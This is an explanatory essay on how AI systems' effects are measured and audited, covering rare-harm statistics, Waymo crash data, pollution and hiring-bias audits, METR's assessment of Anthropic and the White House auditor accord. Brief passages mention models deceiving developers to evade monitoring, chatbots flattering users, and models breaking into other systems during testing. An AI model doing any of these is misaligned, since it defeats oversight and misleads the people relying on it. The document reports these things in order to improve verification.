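- *How many independent units there were.* Students in one classroom share a teacher, so their scores are not independent. With *m* students per classroom and a share ρ of the variation lying between classrooms, the number of students has to be divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,763 students would count for about 390. This is one reason why the confidence interval was so wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.
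- *Who dropped out of the analysis.* Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms (a class in a particular term) because students could have used AI in the exams. The reason is sound, but they adopted the rule after registering their plan. Their main analysis also omits two class-terms in which the tool was never properly introduced, in one case because its answers weren't accurate enough. Other versions of the analysis that kept those two gave similar results.

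Asking users whether a system helped them does not replace measuring its effects. In the survey by Li and colleagues, students who thought the AI had improved their course outnumbered those who thought it had made it worse by 16 to 1, but the ordinary course evaluations showed no detectable change in satisfaction. Of 4,898 students, 2,019 answered the survey, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply.

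### The arithmetic of rare harm

Trials like these can detect effects that many people experience. For rare harms, the usual evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far, and a simple rule shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose each use of a system has the same unknown probability *p* of harming someone, and the uses are independent. The probability of no harm in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* harmless uses would have only a 5 per cent chance:

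(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a company tests a medical chatbot in 1,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At a million conversations a year, that would be 3,000 dangerous answers. Even this upper limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the testers recognise dangerous answers.

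Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths if the cars matched the human rate.

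#### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported that they had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 80 per cent fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

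Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires operators of driverless cars to file. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of traffic in the same areas, weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most. Because the police never hear about many minor crashes, Waymo raises the benchmark for crashes with any injury to account for them.

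Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the allowance for unreported crashes is an estimate. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers these objections by using liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average for human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models. Waymo was involved in that study too, but would have had difficulty hiding claims from insurers.

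The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average human driving in the places where they operate. They can't establish much about deaths, as the engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has long argued. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles of human driving. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a 25 per cent chance of no deaths over that distance.

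Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that happened to hurt nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waiting to discover this fault until enough injuries showed up in the statistics would have been unacceptable.

#### When testing cannot be enough

Some systems must be far more reliable than any fleet could demonstrate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered aircraft software that must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running continuously would need more than 300 years.

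They also calculated the chance that a system that has run without failing will continue to do so. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees the system run for *t* hours without failing. The assessor's updated probability density for λ is *t* × e^(−λ*t*). The probability that the system also survives the next *t* hours is the average of e^(−λ*t*) over that density, which is exactly one half. After ten thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving another ten thousand, but the assessor has almost no assurance that it would survive a billion.

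Littlewood and Strigini examined whether experience with similar systems, careful development, mathematical proof or other evidence could close the gap. They also considered running several independently written versions of a program side by side, but separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. They concluded that each kind of evidence helps but none could justify confidence at that level. Such a system may be safe even if nobody can show it. Their argument is a reason to design systems so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software, and to combine test results with other evidence, for instance in an assurance case.

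Most AI products need far less reliability than that. If an AI tutor gives a wrong explanation once in a thousand answers, ordinary testing can detect this in an afternoon or two. Testing becomes difficult when a single failure could kill many people.

### After release

#### Slow harms

Most trials end before slow effects can appear. The Sierra Leone trial lasted about two months, and few of the classes that Li and colleagues studied had used their tools for a second term. A student who does well in this year's exam with an AI tutor might get worse at studying alone, and neither trial could have detected this decline.

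Doctors may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after study, so something else may explain the fall. But if the effect is real, AI would look better in later trials because it would be compared with doctors whose unaided skills it had eroded.

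#### Missing incident data

Monitoring could reveal such harms if somebody collected the data, but outsiders noticed most of the failures that Mumtaz and colleagues studied. Automated monitoring has gaps even where a company uses it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A provider may never notice a harm spread thinly over many people.

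Reporting duties are growing but remain narrow. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 days, and serious and irreversible disruptions to critical infrastructure within two days. They won't have to report near misses. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition includes some events that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. No widely adopted system collects reports of near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports.

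Even complete incident reports would give only a count. Fifty complaints are a much higher rate for a product with a thousand users than for one with ten million. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is possible because the company publishes its mileage, driverless car operators have to report crashes, and the police record crashes involving human drivers. Buyers of most other AI products could at least ask the vendor how many incidents there were, how it defines an incident, and how often customers used the product over the same period.

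#### Updates

A software update can make an outcome study obsolete before the study is published. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the mammography software, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year when the main results appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. For the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent, although 23 of them gained the highest score and 24 lost it.

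The update therefore improved agreement with what radiologists could already see, but showed no sign of improvement on the cancers they had missed. A comparison on stored cases is output evidence and can't replace a new trial, but it takes few resources and can show whether the old trial is still a reasonable guide. When the software changes during a trial, the result combines the effects of different versions. For example, students in Sierra Leone switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of their trial.

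Another solution is to keep a trial running. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study, randomly assigned students among the available AI tutors and added new tutors as they came out. A company with many users could do something similar by giving a random share of them the previous version for a while and comparing outcomes in the two groups. It would need to stop the trial at once if either version proved harmful.

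#### Gamed targets

A measure can stop being informative once people's pay or sales depend on it. An agency that promises fewer complaints about its algorithm can keep that promise by making the complaint form hard to find. In a more innocent example, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that requiring students to get three answers right in a row increased the number who did so, but did not by itself improve what they knew later.

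Papakonstantinou and colleagues criticise companies for treating time spent with a product as evidence that it is good for people. Time spent measures attention and revenue. Chatbots that flatter users also tend to get better satisfaction ratings while becoming less reliable. A contract that rewards outcomes should therefore include at least one measure the vendor can't easily influence, such as an exam set by somebody else. It should also include occasional checks on things nobody has promised to improve.

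#### Disagreement about benefit

Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that no established measures exist of whether an AI system benefits the people it serves. This is partly a gap in research, but it is also because people want different things. A screening programme that finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary operations may be worthwhile to one woman and not to another. A hospital may value the 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' workload even if its patients do no better.

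The Sierra Leone trial raised the average but did little to help the students who were furthest behind, so whether it succeeded depends on its aim. No one can determine statistically which aim matters more. Teachers, parents and the school authority should agree on the aim before a trial starts, because once the results are known, each side can choose the measure that suits it.

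## Who does the checking: independence, access and enforcement

Google hired an outside company to score the tests in Sierra Leone because few people would have trusted Google's own marking. But Google still chose the company and paid it. Most outside checks of AI have some weakness of this kind, and a buyer can usually find it by asking five questions about the verifier:

1. *Who chose it?* A firm that picks its own verifier can pick a lenient one, and can switch to another next year if it dislikes the result.
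2. *Who pays it?* Payment can include free use of the firm's models, or the prospect of another contract.
3. *What could it see?* A verifier who can test the system, question staff and pull records at random will learn more than one who reads the documents the firm selected.
4. *What may it publish?* The firm may have the right to delete passages or hold back the whole report.
5. *What follows a bad finding?* If nothing does, the firm can accept the criticism and carry on as before.

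A verifier can do well on all five and still have looked only at paperwork, so the buyer also has to ask whether it checked process, outputs or outcomes.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a different system.

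The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

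The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old arrangement, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. This is probably because the regulator could close a plant and tended to act against extreme violations. Honest reports would have been less useful to a regulator without that power.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The method is also easier to apply to emissions than to much of AI auditors' work. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions, but it can't easily repeat an auditor's judgement that a company takes risk seriously. Repeat checks work best for output and outcome evidence, which includes numbers that a second team can try to reproduce.

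A large buyer of AI could copy much of the Gujarat system. It could choose and pay the testing company itself, and deduct the cost from what it pays the vendor. It could then have a second tester repeat twenty randomly chosen tests, without telling the first tester which ones.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI products for bias. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

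The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, sell or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, so an auditor can qualify as independent while depending on its clients for repeat business, as auditors in Gujarat did under the old system.

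#### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 60/200 = 0.30 for men and 40/200 = 0.20 for women. The impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67.

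US federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, although it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. In this example, the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.67 and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected applicant could try to use the figure in a claim against the employer.

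The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance.

Some tools score applicants rather than select them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, then compares the shares as a ratio. This can miss differences in outcomes that matter to applicants, such as who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

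The law requires these figures only for sex and for race or ethnicity. When the city council passed the bill in 2021, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warned that it left out other forms of discrimination, such as disability discrimination. A tool that rejects applicants because a disability affects their speech could therefore have excellent published ratios. In its later work on AI assessments, the group has warned against treating a narrow check as a general judgement of a system.

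#### What employers published

Few employers have posted an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and an outsider can't tell an employer with an exempt tool from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It gives employers an incentive to decide that their tools are exempt and publish nothing, because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anybody who wants to sue them.

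*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the published audits. Two of its six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring technology, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results. The researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations up to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law.

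The city kept no public register of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to search for them. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The audits aren't a random sample of hiring tools, so they can't show how common low ratios are among employers who published nothing.

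Even the favourable ratios are hard to interpret, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the earlier example had another 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/300, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If it selected them all, the rate would be 140/300 and the ratio would rise to 1.56.

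Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28 per cent.

What an audit measured depends on whose data the auditor used:

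| Data | What the impact ratio then describes |
|---|---|
| **The employer's own past applicants** | How the tool affected real people at this employer, which is outcome evidence, although it covers only who advanced |
| **Past applicants pooled from several employers** | An average that may include few or none of this employer's applicants |
| **Test data** | How the tool treats invented or collected cases, which is output evidence |

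Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants, but readers often couldn't tell how many of those people had applied to the employer that posted the audit. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures, which suggests they shared the same underlying analysis. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores randomly, so the ratios calculated from them did not measure the hiring tool.

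Employers, vendors and auditors nevertheless described the results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, but the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave "passes" even to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers with bad results may not have published them, so the auditor may be stricter than its published audits suggest.

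#### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

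The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had access to technical experts elsewhere in the city government but had not consulted them.

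The department mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

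Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, even when the complaint line works, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved and cannot calculate an impact ratio from one case. The department would have to look for violations itself, for example by asking a random sample of large employers which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

The Comptroller was much better placed to check than the auditors employers hire. The department didn't choose or pay the Comptroller's staff, who could interview officials, read the files and publish what they found. But they could only recommend changes. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process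 for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Nobody has therefore established how many of those 17 were real.

### Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Access is harder to arrange for audits of the developers of the most advanced models. An auditor of a hiring system needs little more than a table of applicants and results. An auditor checking whether a developer would notice a dangerous ability in an unreleased model needs access to the model, the internal test results and the people who ran the tests. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, since it could help competitors or attackers.

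#### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for describing how much an outside audit of such a company can establish. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes audits of this kind. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AAL):

- *AAL-1* is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditor has limited access and has to take much of what the company provides on trust. The better outside evaluations that developers now commission are roughly at this level.
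- *AAL-2* extends the audit from single systems to the organisation, and gives the auditor more non-public information against which to check the company's statements.
- *AAL-3* requires access deep and lasting enough that the auditor depends much less on the company's good faith.
- *AAL-4* is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Governments could rely on it in a treaty.

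The AAL scale would help readers because audits with very different access now go by the same name. However, the levels describe how sure the auditor can be of the findings, so an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company is careless. A company that advertises its level without the findings tells buyers very little about how safe it is.

Brundage and colleagues describe audits that would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. These audits would therefore produce evidence about processes and outputs. They would cover effects on users only if the company had made claims about those effects.

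#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent example is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks and abilities of advanced AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had started. The update said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

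A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed staff surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

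The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It was 1.4 times when the team included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

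Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind them and have to trust METR, roughly as readers of Amsterdam's register had to trust the city.

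The agreement between the two organisations limited the damage by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that information is missing and roughly what it covers, whereas undisclosed redactions would have made the report look complete. Anyone who commissions an audit with confidential parts should ask for the same terms.

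Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic. METR received free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mainly to analyse the data. This is a much weaker tie than an audit fee. But METR's wider work depends on companies continuing to give it access, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The commentator SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the assessment came out that METR could not hold Anthropic to account, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.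 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors stationed inside banks, but bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers.

The objection about authority is correct, however well METR behaves. The objection about social ties looks weaker given what METR then published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A verifier that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to publish that. But this is one case, and outsiders can't know what METR would have written about a more embarrassing discovery.

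The benchmark results that METR reviewed are output evidence, while the interviews, surveys and staffing figures are process evidence. METR collected no outcome evidence because it was studying how fast the models improve and what risks follow, not how they affect users. A hospital or school considering buying Claude would learn almost nothing from the assessment about how it would affect patients or pupils there.

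#### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US government that they would bring in outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

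The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House announced the first deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to have its internal safety team in place and an outside auditor under contract by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies are to announce a timetable for their technical controls by the same day. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises are voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

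A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no finished standards to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could both pass while holding themselves to very different rules, unless the regular meetings that the signatories have promised produce a common standard.

The table puts the five questions to the New York law, METR's assessment and the accord, and adds the kind of evidence.

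| | Local Law 144 | METR at Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the verifier?** | The employer or vendor | Anthropic | Each company, as far as announced |
| **Who pays?** | The employer or vendor | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models | Presumably each company |
| **What can it see?** | Data on applicants, or test data | Much internal data and some staff, but not everything | No announced minimum |
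| **What may it publish?** | The employer must post a summary | Its conclusions, minus what Anthropic redacts | No announced duty to publish |
| **What follows a bad finding?** | Nothing follows from a low ratio; the city can penalise a missing audit | Nothing automatic | The board committee should see that the company fixes it |
| **What kind of evidence?** | Narrow outcome evidence, or output evidence | Output and process evidence | Mostly process evidence |

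An auditor under the accord would mainly check whether a company's controls work, which is more useful than checking whether they exist. For example, if a control is supposed to stop a model from breaking into other computer systems, the auditor can try to make the model break into one and see whether anyone notices. Some signatories had already reported incidents of this kind during testing, so auditors would have real cases to start from.

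Companies that want outsiders to believe an audit's result could publish the auditor's contract. Outsiders could then answer most of the five questions from its clauses on access, redaction and dismissal before the audit began. A company could also commit to keeping the same auditor for three years, so that it couldn't replace one for being too critical, or it could let somebody else choose the auditor. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, so the pressure to do any of this will have to come from customers, investors or later laws.

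### Checking the checkers in Britain

A buyer who gets good answers to all five questions may still have hired an incompetent verifier. Accreditation bodies check the competence of organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but anyone can offer to audit an AI system for bias or safety. With its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government is trying to turn this work into a profession.

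The government counted more than 500 companies selling such services in Britain, and identified the quality of their work, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles to growth. Its first step is a consortium of industry, professional bodies and others, which is to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and work out what skills assessors need and what information clients should let them see. The government expects these to become the basis for certifying or registering individual assessors later. It also announced an £11 million fund to develop better assessment methods.

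The work on access could be the most valuable part. Assessors now have to negotiate with each client for training data or incident logs, and a client can hire somebody less demanding. If every registered assessor had to ask for the same minimum, a client couldn't avoid it by switching to another registered assessor. A voluntary code can't achieve this while unregistered assessors can compete for the same contracts.

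The plan applies to all assessors, whether they check process, outputs or outcomes, but it wouldn't change who chooses and pays them. Most of the auditors in Gujarat who reported false readings could take accurate ones, and did so once someone else assigned and checked their work.

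## Why firms find it hard to show that they are better than their rivals

A firm that tests its systems thoroughly, hires a competent independent auditor and fixes the problems the auditor finds has higher costs than a firm that does none of this. It can recover the extra costs only if buyers can tell the two firms apart and will pay for the difference, but buyers often can't tell them apart.

### The market for lemons

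In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the argument to AI. If buyers can't tell a system that produces good results from a worse one marketed in the same language, they discount both sellers' claims equally.

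Suppose that half the firms selling a certain kind of software make a trustworthy system and the other half an untrustworthy one:

| | Trustworthy system | Untrustworthy system |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to a buyer** | 100 | 40 |
| **Cost to make** | 80 | 30 |
| **Seller's profit at a price of 70** | −10 | 40 |
| **Seller's profit at a price of 40** | −40 | 10 |

Suppose a trustworthy AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, an untrustworthy one is worth 40, and half the systems on sale are of each kind. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average value, 70. The better firm would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only untrustworthy systems remain, and offer 40. Selling the trustworthy system for 90 would have gained buyer and seller 10 each, but the sale doesn't happen because buyers can't recognise the better system.

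In practice, the better firm is more likely to cut its spending on care than to close. The cut would save it 50 per system, and buyers wouldn't notice straight away.

The model applies only to qualities that buyers can't judge for themselves. A customer can tell within a week whether a coding assistant writes programs that run. An employer can use screening software for years without learning whether it rejects good applicants, because it never sees how those applicants would have done the job. AI companies can therefore grow quickly by selling abilities such as coding, and still earn nothing extra for fairness or safety that customers can't see.

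### How strict a certificate has to be

A certificate could solve the problem by telling buyers which systems are which. Take 200 sellers, 100 of each kind, and a certificate that 95 of the trustworthy systems pass. If 60 of the untrustworthy ones also pass, the average value of a certified system is:

(95 × 100 + 60 × 40) / 155 ≈ 77

The better firm needs at least 80, so it still leaves. If only 20 untrustworthy systems pass, the average is:

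(95 × 100 + 20 × 40) / 115 ≈ 90

Now the better firm makes a profit of about 10 per sale, from which it has to pay for the certificate. The break-even point is just under 48 untrustworthy systems.

A badge helps only if untrustworthy systems fail to earn it. Making it easier for trustworthy systems to earn achieves very little. If all 100 trustworthy systems earned the badge instead of 95, and 60 untrustworthy ones still did, the price would rise by less than one.

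Even the stricter certificate can also fail if there are few good sellers or if sellers can retake the test. If only 40 of the 200 systems were trustworthy, 38 of them would pass along with 32 untrustworthy ones, and certified systems would be worth about 73. If sellers can retake the test and an untrustworthy system has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each time, 59 per cent of such systems will have passed after four attempts. With equal numbers of trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, the price then falls to about 78, and the better firm leaves.

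A buyer can ask a certifier how many applicants failed and how often they may reapply. A low failure rate may mean that the test is too easy or that bad firms didn't apply. An accreditation body could find out more by submitting a system with known faults, without telling the certifier, to see whether it passes.

#### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a badge can be informative even when nobody inspects the product. Spence considered employers who can't observe how able applicants are. They can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, if able people find it easier to complete. In general, a signal works if it is worth acquiring for good sellers but not for bad ones.

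The earlier figures show how large the difference in cost has to be. Suppose buyers pay 100 for a system with the signal and 40 for one without it. The trustworthy firm's system costs 80 to make, so the firm gains from the signal if the signal costs less than 20 per sale. The untrustworthy firm earns a profit of 10 per sale without the signal and 70 with it, before the cost of the signal, so only a cost above 60 would deter it.

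No flat fee can keep the untrustworthy firm from buying the badge while still letting the trustworthy firm buy it. At a fee of 10, both firms buy it. At 30, only the untrustworthy firm can afford it, because it spent less on making its product. This may partly explain why websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more often untrustworthy than those without one.

A guarantee can meet both conditions. Suppose each firm promises to pay the buyer 300 if the system fails in a defined way within a year, and that 2 per cent of trustworthy systems and 25 per cent of untrustworthy ones fail in this way. The promise costs the trustworthy firm an average of 6 per sale and the untrustworthy firm 75. But the seller has to be solvent when the buyer claims, and the buyer has to be able to notice and prove the failure. A guarantee against crashes is therefore much easier to write than one against unfair rejections.

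### Obstacles to proving good results

#### Copied commitments

A careless company can quickly copy a careful rival's AI policy. Even a good policy fails Spence's condition, that a signal must cost less for the better firm, because the text costs both companies about the same. Evidence that a company followed its policy is harder to copy, but outsiders may not see it. *Don't Trust the Process* notes that AI companies may be tempted to overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and that limited outside access makes this easier.

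#### The price of disclosure

A firm that publishes its system's weaknesses helps its opponents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that documents recording these weaknesses give regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a roadmap, and that a risk a firm recorded and didn't fix can harm it more than one it never acknowledged. Suppose one vendor reports that its hiring tool selects women 0.74 times as often as men, and its rival reports nothing. A rejected applicant's lawyer can quote the 0.74 in court, and the rival's sales staff can quote it to customers, even if their own tool does worse, at 0.6.

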